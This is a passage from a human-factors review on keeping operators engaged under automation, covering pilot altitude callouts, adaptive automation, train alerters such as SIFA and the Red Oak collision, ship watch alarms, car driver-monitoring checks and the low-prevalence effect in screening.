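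Chance could also explain much of the disagreement. The experiments that found no benefit were mostly small, and at least one had few targets for people to miss, so their results are compatible with a benefit as large as the one from general-knowledge questions. The positive results also have weaknesses, since the 30% reduction may be partly due to feedback and the late talkers were a group of ten. The strongest single result is therefore Mishler and Chen's, which was about two fewer misses in a video that people could not control. None of the automation experiments in the table required anyone to take manual control and deal with a failure.

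A better test would give everyone the same realistic watch and divide them into four groups. The first would have no added task, the second would get tasks at random times, and the third would get tasks triggered by sensors. Each person in the fourth would get tasks at the same points in the watch as someone in the third, so only the third group's tasks would match the person's own lapses. The test would need about 34 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit the size of Mishler and Chen's between any two groups.

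## How flight decks keep pilots involved

Airline pilots do several routine tasks that keep them involved in an automated flight. They call out altitudes and autopilot modes, compare position and fuel with the plan, check each other's settings and sometimes fly by hand. Each task can catch a real error or maintain a skill the crew may need, unlike the quiz questions and digit puzzles in the experiments.

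Some of the routine goes back to 1972, when the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet, busy with a landing-gear light, did not notice they were descending into the Florida Everglades. *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) describes how airlines responded by redefining the two pilots' roles. The pilot flying operates the controls or directs the autopilot. The pilot monitoring helps with other duties but mainly watches for anything wrong, and must call out when the aircraft approaches or leaves an assigned altitude.

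### The tasks on one flight

The twin-engine airliner described earlier is cruising on autopilot at 37,000 feet. The table lists the tasks its pilots do between cruise and landing, and whether each task is inserted.

| Task | Protects the flight directly? | Keeps pilots aware? | Inserted task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint and fuel checks | Yes, can reveal a wrong route or a leak | Yes, of position and progress | Yes, if a computer tracks both |
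| Mode callouts | Yes, can reveal that the autopilot is not doing what the pilots intended | Yes, of what the automation is doing | No, because often nothing else checks this |
| Altitude callouts | Yes, can stop the aircraft flying through its assigned altitude | Yes, of height | Partly, because an alerting device does a similar job |
| Cross-checks by the monitoring pilot | Yes, can catch a misheard or mistyped instruction | Yes, of the other pilot's actions | No |
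| Hand flying when the autopilot could continue | Not at the time, but it keeps up a skill | Yes, of how the aircraft is handling | Yes |

At a waypoint, the pilots can confirm that the next point, and the course and distance to it, match the flight plan. That would expose a mistake like the one at Cali. It may also restore a pilot's sense of position. *Thoughts in flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014) mentions two earlier studies by Casner of pilots navigating visually. Those who used advanced navigation equipment lost track of where they were, but even a perfunctory conversation about where they were and where they were going reversed this. If the same holds in airliners, a waypoint check of a few seconds could help pilots regain their sense of position.

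An autopilot has many modes, such as holding a selected altitude or following a programmed descent. When the mode changes, a pilot reads the new one aloud from the display rather than from the switch. In a 1996 *Flight International* article by Learmount, Bernard Ziegler, then head of engineering at Airbus, explained that pilots sometimes take the position of a control as proof that the aircraft has carried out the command. For example, they may see the throttle lever moving and assume that the automation is holding the right speed. Similarly, a pilot who calls out the mode they have just selected without checking the display has not confirmed that the autopilot is in that mode.

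Before the descent, a pilot can work out where it should begin. Suppose the airliner is at 37,000 feet and air traffic control wants it to cross a waypoint at 16,000 feet. Losing 21,000 feet takes 10.5 minutes at 2,000 feet a minute. If the airliner covers 5.5 nautical miles a minute, it should start down about 58 miles before the waypoint. The flight management system calculates this too, but a pilot who has worked it out will be suspicious if the aircraft is still level at 40 miles out, when it would need to descend at nearly 2,900 feet a minute.

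As the airliner nears 16,000 feet, the monitoring pilot calls out the altitude and both pilots watch it level off. An alerting device usually sounds at about the same time. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) warned that such devices were meant to back up the pilots but had in practice become the primary alert after long periods of dependable service. If a pilot waits for the alert before calling out the altitude, the callout is no longer an independent check.

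Cross-checks are part of the primary task. When a controller assigns a new altitude, one pilot sets it and the other compares the setting with what they heard. The autopilot will fly to the wrong altitude if the crew select it, so another person has to catch the error.

A pilot may disconnect the autopilot close to the runway and land by hand. On a clear day when the automation could have continued, this resembles the manual period that Bainbridge suggested for plant operators, but it may not exercise the skills that fade most. The pilots in Casner and Schooler's callout study also flew by hand in the same sessions. Their aircraft control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising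 a failed instrument. Steering by hand along a route that the computer has drawn on a map gives little practice at any of these.

### How often pilots miss callouts

To find out how reliably pilots make altitude callouts, Casner and Schooler recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours. Each acted as the monitoring pilot for two arrivals and one approach in a NASA simulator. The three segments lasted about 16 minutes each and included nine callouts in total. The pilot in the other seat did whatever the participant asked but volunteered no help. Roughly every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether the participant was thinking about the flight or about something else.

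The pilots missed 35 of the 142 callouts that the researchers could score, or about one in four. Only one pilot made all nine callouts. Performance did not decline from the first callout of a flight to the third, so the misses were not due to a vigilance decrement, although the flights were short.

Monitoring pilots seldom watched for long without doing something else. At 22% of the moments sampled, they were talking to someone or operating equipment. These duties broke up the monitoring but also interfered with it. Pilots made 82% of the callouts that fell due while they were free, but only 42% of those that fell due while they were busy with something else. They did not seem to postpone other work to keep themselves free for callouts, perhaps because a pilot can't easily ignore a controller or a colleague.

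The pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 43% of the time when they were free and 10% of the time when they were busy. Their role also seemed to matter. With the highest level of automation, both pilots had about the same amount of free time, but participants had unrelated thoughts 21% of the time as the pilot flying and 41% as the pilot monitoring. Casner and Schooler suggest that people feel less involved in a flight once someone has told them to monitor it.

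Much of the daydreaming was well timed. During an approach, controllers issued altitudes one at a time, with gaps between them, and 32 of the 38 thoughts unrelated to the flight came in those gaps. During an arrival, the altitudes followed one another with few gaps, but pilots' minds wandered anyway. Pilots made 91% of the callouts due just before they reported thinking about the flight, and 68% of those due just before they reported thinking about something else.

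Casner and Schooler linked 23 of the 35 missed callouts to other duties, mind wandering or both. The link to mind wandering is loose, because pilots could be asked about their thoughts as much as two minutes before or after the callout. A pilot whose mind wanders a third of the time will sometimes report mind wandering near a missed callout by coincidence.

A pending callout may help a little to keep pilots attentive. In Casner and Schooler's study, pilots' minds wandered about 30% of the time when they had a callout coming up and 43% when they didn't, and the difference remained significant after allowing for how busy they were. The study can't test the effect of callouts directly, since no pilot flew without them. The airline captain Robert Sumwalt suggested in 2003 that pilots should actively monitor more features of the flight. Casner and Schooler were doubtful, because their pilots already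 had to monitor altitude and still daydreamed and missed callouts. Monitoring more features would also create more moments when two duties coincide, which is when the pilots did worst.

### What pilots think about when the automation works

*Thoughts in flight*, a related study, examined what the pilot flying thinks about during an automated descent. Eighteen 747-400 pilots flew a simulated arrival into New York's Kennedy airport that required them to cross two waypoints at set altitudes. They could let the flight management system run the whole descent, or choose each altitude and speed themselves and have the autopilot carry out their choices. Eight times during the arrival, they reported whether they were thinking about the task at hand, something broader about the flight, such as planning ahead, or something unrelated.

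| Situation | Task at hand | Broader thoughts about the flight | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer ran the descent | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Pilot chose altitudes and speeds | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Flight was meeting its targets | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Flight was missing its targets | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| A pilot was operating the automation | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Nobody was operating it | 24% | 52% | 25% |

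Pilots thought ahead more when they used more automation, as its designers had hoped. Their unrelated thoughts depended less on the level of automation than on whether the flight was going well and whether they had something to do. Because the pilots chose their own level of automation, only 24 of the 144 answers came from the less automated kind of descent, so the comparison between levels is shaky. The unrelated thoughts may have been harmless, since they came mostly when the flight was on target. But the pilots knew that someone was evaluating them, and the arrival was fairly demanding, so their minds would probably wander more on a long cruise.

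Casner and Schooler proposed that automation could "check in" when all is well by giving pilots tasks that bring them back into the loop. Casner also argued in The Christian Science Monitor's *Are commercial airliners too automated?* that computers should let pilots participate more during quiet moments. A check-in would be an extra task given when pilots are idle. Neither study tested one, and the later study suggests that a check-in would compete with a callout if it arrived just as the callout was due.

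The effort a check-in takes also depends on its subject. According to Adams and Pew, in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, staying aware is itself mental work that competes with a pilot's other tasks. Pilots take in information more easily when it relates to what they are working on. A pilot following the guidance beam down to a runway will quickly notice a drift away from it, but will be slow to interpret a message about something else. A question about the descent therefore takes less effort to answer during the descent than during an engine problem. This supports Wiener and Curry's view that added duties should relate to the primary task, but adds the condition that they also relate to what the pilot is doing at that moment.

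### The case for leaving pilots work a computer could do

Charles Billings of NASA set out the best-known argument for keeping pilots busy with real work. He argued that the pilot is legally responsible for the safety of the flight and so has to be in command. To command effectively, the pilot must be involved, and to be involved, the pilot must be informed. Pilots must also be able to monitor the automation, so it has to behave predictably, because they can spot abnormal behaviour only if they know what is normal. The automation should in turn monitor the pilots, who also fail in unpredictable ways, and each should have information about the other's intended actions.

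Billings wanted pilots to have an active role, but accepted that this could mean managing the automation instead of steering the aircraft. A pilot who sets goals for the flight management system and checks its progress satisfies the principle of involvement, while one who has spent two hours only watching probably doesn't.

Billings also gave a practical reason for having a pilot at all. Aircraft, weather and air traffic control sometimes behave in ways that no designer foresaw. People can pick out a signal in noise, reason under uncertainty and adapt past experience to a new problem. In 1991, he thought no computer could yet do this across the range of situations that might arise in flight. That part of the argument has weakened as computers have improved, but the argument from responsibility doesn't depend on what computers can do.

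Paul Schutte of NASA turned similar ideas into a method, which he called complemation, for dividing work between pilots and automation. In *Synergistic Allocation of Flight Expertise on the Flight Deck (SAFEdeck)*, Schutte, Goodrich and Williams contrast it with Fitts's list and with the practice of automating everything possible and leaving the pilot the rest. In complemation, the designer first asks why a human must be in the cockpit. If the answer is to handle emergencies and surprises, the designer gives the pilot whatever regular work keeps them fit to do so, even where the automation might do parts of that work better.

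SAFEdeck is a cockpit design based on this method. The pilot controls the automation through the stick and throttle. To follow an airway, the pilot steers the aircraft onto it, selects it from the options and pulls a trigger. The automation then flies the aircraft along it. Before the next major change of course or altitude, the system alerts the pilot, who has to take over, make the turn or level off, and engage the automation again.

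If a pilot misses a planned change of airway, the automation makes the change but sounds a warning that takes real effort to silence, so that pilots don't learn to leave the job to it. If the pilot does not respond at the next change either, the automation transmits an emergency signal and flies to the nearest suitable airport to land. The manual turns are inserted tasks, because the automation could make them. They are also real flying, they come at points where the pilot has a decision to make anyway, and missing one does not endanger the flight.

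Schutte and colleagues tested a simplified version of SAFEdeck on 24 experienced pilots who were not qualified to fly on instruments alone. Each flew four simulated flights of about an hour, under manual control, full automation or SAFEdeck. When the automation failed, pilots noticed sooner with SAFEdeck than with full automation. They found SAFEdeck less mentally demanding than manual flying and preferred it to both alternatives. Many other measures showed no significant difference.

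The quicker detection is encouraging, but the manual turns may not have caused it. SAFEdeck also replaced the usual controls with a single way of commanding the aircraft, which could by itself have made a failure easier to notice. A fairer test would compare two versions with the same controls and displays, only one of which required the pilot to make the turns.

### The case for automating everything possible

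Engineers on the other side argue that a cockpit with less human involvement should be safer, because investigators blame most accidents on human error and hardly ever blame the automation. Some of the accident record supports them. Billings reported that accidents in which crews flew a sound aircraft into the ground fell sharply after warning systems for this hazard came into use in 1975. Boeing research that Learmount cites found that highly automated airliners had a lower accident rate than their predecessors. A computer would also have made the one in four altitude callouts that pilots missed because they were talking to a controller.

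Schutte and colleagues reply that pilots now do much less, yet investigators still name human error as the cause of most accidents. But human error could cause most accidents even if automation had prevented many of them. If, to use invented numbers, human error caused 70 of 100 accidents before automation and 28 of 40 after it, its share would stay at 70% even though it caused 42 fewer accidents. A better reply is that accident records leave out the flights that pilots saved. Removing pilots would prevent their errors but also these rescues, which nobody has reliably counted.

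The safety record also supports automation that monitors pilots, which Billings wanted more of, more than automation that takes over their tasks. Ground warnings alert the crew and leave the response to them. The success of these warnings is a reason to add alerts and backups, but it doesn't show that pilots should give up the tasks that keep them involved.

Some people who built automated cockpits came to think they had automated too much. Jean-Pierre Daniel, who worked on the Airbus A310, told Learmount that airlines had pressed hard for enough automation to make a flight engineer unnecessary. By 1994 he had concluded that "Pilots have to be able to act in order to maintain awareness", and that their workload might have to increase. He left open what the extra work should be.

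### Handing control back for a while

One way to keep pilots involved is to return an automated task to them from time to time. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether this form of adaptive automation helps people notice failures. Over three 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation, participants kept a marker on target and managed fuel by hand while watching for failures of the engine automation.

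Everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then handed it back to the automation. In a second group, only people who had been detecting too few failures took over. The control groups left the engines to the automation throughout. All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, the first two groups detected significantly more for the remaining 40 minutes or so of the experiment.

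This is some of the best evidence for an inserted task in aviation, because participants became better at noticing that the automation had failed, and the improvement lasted after the task ended. Both a fixed schedule and one based on performance produced an improvement. However, the participants were already busy with two other tasks they did by hand. The manual period may have corrected their neglect of automation they trusted, and it might do less for a pilot who has almost nothing to do.

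It is also unclear why ten minutes of handling the engines helped. It gives people practice at recognising a fault, reminds them that faults occur and breaks up the session. Comparing it with ten minutes of an unrelated task would help to separate these explanations. If practice is the reason, pilots should take manual control of the same system they later have to monitor, and flying by hand would do little for their attention to the fuel. The students in Pop and colleagues' study also improved through a related task, clicking on the aircraft they were monitoring.

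### Letting brain signals decide

A schedule can't tell whether the pilot needs the work. In *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995) described a NASA system that used an EEG to decide. Fast beta waves tend to be stronger when people are alert and busy, while slower alpha and theta waves tend to be stronger when they are relaxed or drowsy. The most successful of the candidate measures combined the three:

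engagement = beta power / (alpha power + theta power)

If beta is 6, alpha 8 and theta 4, in arbitrary units, engagement is 0.5. If beta falls to 4 while alpha rises to 10 and theta to 6, engagement drops to 0.25. When engagement drops like this, the system switches a task from automatic to manual, and it returns the task to the automation when engagement recovers. Engineers call this negative feedback, because each change in engagement triggers a response that opposes it.

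Pope and colleagues compared measures of engagement by also running the loop in reverse, so that low engagement led to more automation. A good measure should produce stable operation when the loop opposes changes in engagement and unstable operation when it reinforces them. A measure unrelated to engagement would behave much the same either way. The formula above showed the expected pattern best.

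That result concerns the measure and doesn't show that pilots perform better when their brain signals control the automation. A later experiment came closer to showing this. People whose own brain signals controlled the switching did a tracking task more accurately, and reported less workload, than people given the exact sequence of switches that another person's signals had produced. Because the sequences matched, the switching alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the benefit was in tracking, whereas a pilot in cruise needs to notice a rare fault. A cockpit version would also need to avoid handing over a task during a radio call.

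### Asking first or taking over

The system can offer a task or impose it, regardless of who decides when. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches with 24 US Army aviators. In ten-minute blocks, the aviators responded to lights, followed radio instructions, kept a moving circle on target and managed fuel levels. A computer model estimated their workload from the combination of tasks in progress, in place of the sensors a real system would need. When the estimate was too high, the system automated a task, and when it was too low, the system gave one back.

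In the voluntary condition, a switch changed colour to suggest the change, and the pilot decided whether to make it. In the forced condition, the system made the change and the pilot couldn't reverse it. The researchers also varied the display. A detailed version showed the workload estimate and the limits that triggered a change, and a plain version showed neither.

The clearest difference was in how well pilots understood the situation when the simulation froze and they were questioned. With the plain display, comprehension averaged 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 when pilots chose the changes in automation and 0.70 when the changes were forced. With the detailed display, the averages were 0.82 and 0.57. Part of the difference may come from pilots remembering their own actions. One question was which tasks had been automated in the previous round, which gave an obvious advantage to pilots who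 had made the switches themselves.

Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary changes and a plain display by default, with detail shown only when it is needed. The case for the plain display is weaker. Taken together, their workload measures were higher with the detailed display, but the aviators' own ratings ranged only from about 60 to 62 out of 100 across all four conditions. According to the summary, the plain display also helped aviators anticipate what would happen next, but average anticipation scores were higher with the detailed display (0.72 and 0.54) than with the plain one (0.21 and 0.36).

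More important for keeping people attentive, pilots looked less at the automated tasks when changes were voluntary, which the researchers took as a sign of greater trust. But the automation performed at only 80% to 85%, so some of that looking was worthwhile. People who feel in control of when to delegate may check less afterwards. A voluntary system also lets a bored operator refuse the work, which defeats the purpose if the operator is too drowsy to judge. The experiment did not test this, because its blocks were short and busy.

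A cockpit could combine the two methods by offering a task first and escalating only if the pilot doesn't respond, as SAFEdeck does when the pilot misses a course change.

### Regulators and smaller crews

Regulators have adopted much of Billings's thinking. A design standard from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, cites him in requiring that automated systems never remove the user from command. The standard also permits automation only where it improves performance without reducing human involvement. Taken literally, this second requirement would rule out the autopilot, so designers have to apply it to overall involvement. If a machine takes over the steering, the person needs another active part in the job.

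In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions. It had seen more manual handling errors and feared that constant use of automation would erode pilots' skills. Its 2022 circular on flight path management covers both manual flying and monitoring. Hand flying requires closer monitoring by the other pilot, so the obvious time for it is a quiet period with good weather and light traffic, when that pilot has fewer other duties.

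All of these methods assume two pilots. If one pilot rested during cruise, as in the European project that IFATCA describes, the other would lose both the cross-checks and the small talk about position that was enough to restore awareness in Casner's experiment. The European Union's aviation safety agency concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could adequately show this arrangement to be as safe as two pilots on duty.

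An AI assistant might fill part of the gap, but its effect on the pilot would depend on what it says and when. If the assistant makes the altitude callouts, they will be more reliable, but the pilot will have one less reason to look at the altimeter. If it speaks only when the pilot misses one, the pilot keeps the task and gains a backup, but may learn to wait for the reminder, as Billings warned about altitude alerts. An assistant could also ask the pilot where they would divert if an engine failed now, and follow up on the answer as a colleague would. This would resemble the conversation that helped Casner's pilots, but they were talking to another person, and a lone pilot at three in the morning may not take a computer's question as seriously.

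## Prompts that demand a response in trains, ships and cars

An airline pilot normally has a colleague who would notice if they fell asleep, but many train drivers, ships' officers and motorists drive or keep watch alone. A machine therefore checks on them with a response prompt, the simplest kind of inserted task. A light flashes or an alarm sounds, the person responds, and a timer restarts.

A response to a prompt could be evidence of presence, wakefulness or understanding. Presence means that somebody is at the controls and able to move. Wakefulness means that they aren't asleep or close to it. Understanding means that they have situational awareness at all three of Endsley's levels. A train driver who presses a button on time is present, but may be half asleep, or wide awake and unaware that the last signal was red.

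### How a train checks on its driver

Some early diesel and electric locomotives had a deadman pedal, which stopped the train if the driver's foot came off it. Peter, Fuchs and colleagues (1983) pointed out in *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* that a dead body or any heavy object could hold such a control down. The German Federal Railway's device, SIFA, therefore required the driver to hold down a pedal or lever and release it briefly at least once every 35 seconds. A lamp came on after 30 seconds without a release, a horn sounded at 32.5 seconds, and the train braked at 35. It also braked if the driver let go for more than five seconds.

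American locomotives have an alerter, which counts ordinary driving as a response. Under the federal rule, which FindLaw reproduces, the timer can restart when the engineer (train driver) moves the throttle or a brake control, sounds the horn or bell, or presses a reset button. If the engineer does none of these before the interval ends, an alarm sounds. On newer locomotives, a light comes on at least five seconds before the alarm. If the engineer still doesn't respond, the brakes stop the train.

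The interval depends on speed:

interval in seconds = 2,400 / speed in miles per hour

At 60 mph the engineer can go 40 seconds without responding, and at 30 mph, 80 seconds. The train covers two-thirds of a mile in both cases because the formula sets a fixed distance between responses. Below 20 mph the interval stays at about two minutes.

### The collision at Red Oak

Just before 7 a.m. on 17 April 2011, a coal train ran into the back of a stationary maintenance train near Red Oak, Iowa. The coal train's engineer and conductor died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, concluded in *Collision of BNSF Coal Train* (2012) that both had fallen asleep because of irregular work schedules and medical conditions.

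The train had passed a red signal that allowed it to continue only if it could stop within half the distance the crew could see. It climbed a hill at 11 or 12 mph and gathered speed on the other side. In the last 15 minutes, the alerter went off three times. Each time, its light flashed for five seconds and its alarm sounded for another two or three before the engineer pressed the reset button. Investigators compared such resets to "snooze alarms". They thought he was most likely asleep until the sound woke him, and then awake long enough to press the button but not to control the train.

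The delay alone is weak evidence of sleep, since an engineer who was awake but distracted might also wait for the sound. But the stationary train was in view for about 43 seconds, and nobody applied the brakes.

The engineer had also moved the throttle several times, the last time 1 minute 53 seconds before the impact. That movement restarted the timer, and the next alarm was due about seven seconds after the collision. So the alerter would not have prevented the crash even if the engineer had died just after moving the throttle. The train travelled 3,344 feet between the last throttle movement and the impact, and the crew could have seen the obstacle only for the final 1,364 feet.

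After an earlier collision at Macdona, Texas, the NTSB explained that adjusting the controls and resetting the alerter are "highly practiced, nearly reflexive, motor responses". A person falling asleep can keep making them after losing the ability to work out what a signal means.

### Responding while half asleep

German researchers had found much the same decades earlier. Peter and colleagues interviewed about 50 train drivers, who said that working the SIFA became instinctive within days and second nature within months. Some described drivers who had closed their eyes, dropped their heads or snored, but still released the pedal a few times before the horn first sounded. On ordinary journeys, most drivers settled into a rhythm of one release every 10 to 20 seconds, well before the lamp was due. Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues had already concluded in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators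 and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device* (1977) that this rhythm lets drivers operate the device correctly even when their alertness is low.

Peter and colleagues put people in a dark, silent chamber for 160 minutes with their eyes closed and a SIFA pedal to work, and recorded their EEGs. One person's EEG showed long spells of drowsiness, down to light sleep, but this person still released the pedal at intervals well below 20 seconds and never triggered a warning. The recordings also showed a brief burst of arousal around each release, after which people often became drowsy again.

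These were sample recordings from a room designed to make people drowsy, with no train to drive. The same team's experiments on real roads are more informative. People drove at night on monotonous routes with a simulated SIFA in the car. Their driving deteriorated markedly, but they still worked the device satisfactorily, even without training.

The NTSB had been more optimistic about alerters when it investigated a 2005 collision at Anding, Mississippi. The locomotive at fault had no alerter, but one would have gone off four or five times in the four minutes before the train overran a stop signal. The investigators thought it unlikely that an engineer could reset it that often by reflex "without any increase in his awareness". The German recordings suggest that awareness can rise at each prompt and fall again before the next signal, and the three resets at Red Oak fit that pattern.

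The Federal Railroad Administration (2024), the US rail safety regulator, funded small simulator studies of whether engineers become habituated to alerts, and the researchers did not observe habituation. In these studies, habituation meant responding less to an alarm that sounds too often. The SIFA drivers responded reliably but thought about it less, so a study that counts responses could miss the problem.

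Alerters can still be useful. The NTSB cites a major freight railroad on which alerters stopped four trains in six months, and some of those engineers may have been asleep or ill. It also cites a federal working group's finding that poor alertness probably contributed to nearly 30% of collisions over five years, and that about 70% of the locomotives in those collisions had alerters. Alerters clearly don't prevent every such collision, but the figures don't measure how many they prevent, because they exclude trains that didn't crash.

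### Attempts to make the response require thought

After a collision at Sugar Valley, Georgia, in 1990, the NTSB concluded that the engineer could have cancelled the alerter while asleep, and asked the regulator to look for a better design. A contractor proposed a prototype but judged the market too small to develop it. In 1999 the board called for a "cognitive alerter" that engineers could not reset by reflex, then closed the recommendation in 2002 because no such device existed. *Effectiveness of Cognitive-Based and Conventional Alerters for Locomotive Engineers* (Dattel, Popkin and Pollard, 2002) compared a conventional alerter with a simple mental task, but the first phase involved only four students.

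The regulator instead requires that at least three kinds of control movement restart the timer, on the theory that using different controls takes more thought than repeating one action. But the rule also requires a reset button, so an engineer can restart the timer by pressing the same button every time.

Counting ordinary driving as a response is another weakness, because automation may do some of the driving. In a later collision between Union Pacific trains, the NTSB found that an automatic horn sequencer, which sounds the horn without repeated action by the engineer, had kept the alerter from operating. In *Technical Bulletin MP&E 18-01*, Herrmann later gave inspectors guidance on requiring a manual reset to restart the timer. The Federal Railroad Administration (2026) has also used a full-size locomotive simulator to study systems that monitor engineers directly for fatigue and distraction.

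### The watch alarm on a ship's bridge

An officer may be alone on a ship's bridge at night while the autopilot holds the course. The International Maritime Organization's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002) set out how a machine should check on that officer. The alarm stays silent for between 3 and 12 minutes, a period that only the ship's master can change. Then it escalates:

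| Time after the silent period | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A light flashes on the bridge |
| 15 seconds | An alarm sounds on the bridge |
| 30 seconds | An alarm sounds where the master or a back-up officer is |
| 2 minutes | An alarm sounds for other crew who could help |

On larger ships the last step can come up to 90 seconds later, which gives the master more time to reach the bridge. The remote alarms must be loud enough to wake people. Unlike the train devices, the system doesn't stop the ship, so it depends on someone else being able to reach the bridge.

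One action by the officer cancels all the warnings and starts a new silent period. To make cheating difficult, the standard requires that holding a reset button down does not extend the period, and that the buttons are in places with a proper view out. Whoever responds is therefore likely to be in the right part of the bridge, but may not be looking through the window.

According to the standard, the system "monitors the awareness" of the officer, but its stated purpose is to detect "operator disability", which is closer to what a button can detect. An officer could sleep for 12 minutes, during which a ship at 15 knots would travel three nautical miles, then wake when the bridge alarm sounds and press the button within 15 seconds without anyone else knowing.

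The 2002 standard included an automatic mode, in which the alarm ran only while the autopilot was on. Lloyd's Register reports that the organization later advised ships not to use this mode because it conflicts with the main convention on safety at sea. Cult of Sea explains that the alarm has to run whenever a ship is under way. The basic check has changed little. A draft technical standard, IEC's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2026), still has silent periods of 3, 6 or 12 minutes and a single-action reset.

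### Steering-wheel and eye checks in cars

Some partly automated cars monitor the driver by measuring the slight turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. If the sensor detects no force for a set time, the car typically displays a message, then sounds a warning, and eventually turns off the automation. Other cars use a camera to monitor where the driver is looking.

In *Improving Driver Engagement During L2 Automation*, Pradhan, Crossman and Sypniewski tested a gaze check with three steps. After seven seconds of inattention, a bar of lights flashed yellow. Five seconds later, it flashed red and the seat vibrated. After another five seconds, a tone sounded as well, and the driver had to take control. At 70 mph, a car travels about 700 feet before the first warning and a third of a mile before the last.

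The fullest official findings on such checks concern Tesla's Autopilot. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, closed a nearly three-year investigation in April 2024. According to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*, the NHTSA looked at 956 crashes and set aside more than half, for reasons such as insufficient data or another party being at fault. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the regulator concluded that a "weak driver engagement system" was not appropriate for such permissive automation, and that this created a "critical safety gap".

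According to the regulator's closing summary, Autopilot was easy to turn on and took strong control of the driving, which encouraged drivers to trust it, but it did too little to keep them involved. Crash records alone can't show how many of these crashes a stricter check would have prevented.

By then, Tesla had recalled more than two million vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls may be insufficient in certain circumstances. The five-part remedy was meant to strengthen the controls and show drivers more clearly which mode the car was in. After crashes in updated cars and preliminary tests of its own, NHTSA opened a second investigation to assess whether the recall was adequate.

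In September 2026 a Democratic member of Congress urged the regulator to act on misuse of Autopilot and Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026). In November, Hill and Parkinson (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026) found three more fatal crashes in which federal filings listed one of the two systems as engaged. The public versions of these filings are redacted, and an engaged system doesn't by itself show that the driver was inattentive.

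### Checking hands, eyes or knowledge

The table shows what each check can detect. The last row is a hypothetical prompt that the driver could answer only by knowing what is on the road.

| Check | Presence | Wakefulness | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFA or alerter | Yes, unless another device resets the timer | Only around the moment of response | No |
| Bridge watch alarm | Yes, near a window | Only around the moment of response | No |
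| Steering-wheel sensor | Usually, though a weight might imitate a hand | Poorly, since a drowsy driver's hand can rest on the wheel | No |
| Gaze camera | Yes | Fairly well, if it recognises closed eyes | No, only where the eyes are pointing |
| Question about the road | Yes | Yes, when the driver answers | Partly, for the subject of the question |

A gaze check has an advantage over a button or a steering-wheel sensor because it measures something the driver needs to do anyway, and does so continuously, leaving no long gaps in which to doze. But a driver might learn to glance up every six seconds, and can look at the road while thinking about something else. The 747 pilots who missed altitude callouts while daydreaming would probably have passed many gaze checks.

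Pradhan and colleagues compared their gaze check with a system that displayed what was ahead on the road and what the car would do. If the driver had not looked at the road for three seconds in a row during the past 30, the system also sounded a chime, played a spoken description and vibrated the seat. One message was "Highway entrance ramp ahead; please scan for traffic". Seven people tried each system on a 15-minute simulated drive while watching videos or looking things up on a tablet.

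With the information, drivers looked at the road for 77% of the last seconds before a takeover, compared with 58% with the gaze check. They also said they had been more aware of each situation before it occurred. But while the automation was driving, they looked away from the road 60% of the time, compared with 52% with the gaze check. This may be partly because they trusted the automation more, but the system also let them look away for longer before warning them.

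The awareness ratings are weak evidence, because drivers gave them after the drives and one system had announced what was coming. The statistical tests also treated each person's many answers as if they came from different people. Still, the results suggest that a prompt can direct attention to the right moment without increasing it overall.

Drivers did not have to show that they had taken in these messages. To check, the car would have to ask a question, such as which lane is about to close. Mishler and Chen's spoken questions about the road did not help people detect hazards, so such questions might improve the car's information about the driver more than the driver's attention to the road. The car also could not judge the answer unless it had detected the closed lane itself, yet the driver's attention matters most when the car has missed something.

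## Planted test items and approval prompts in screening and AI oversight

A computer that plants a test item always has the right answer, so it avoids the problem a car has in checking a driver's answers. Airports have long added pictures of weapons to X-ray images to keep baggage screeners alert to threats they almost never see, and some researchers now propose planting errors for people who supervise AI.

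### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search artificial baggage images. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Detection can be even worse for rarer items. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

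One explanation is that people become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one (their criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations on average), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) did not change significantly. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which can happen when journals publish mainly striking results.

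The formula for the best β showed that a cautious criterion makes sense when targets are rare. With one real weapon in 10,000 bags and equal weight on all four outcomes, adding false weapons to 3% of bags lowers the best β from nearly 10,000 to about 32, if the screener considers them as important to find as real ones. Planting therefore gives a sensible screener a reason to report doubtful cases more often.

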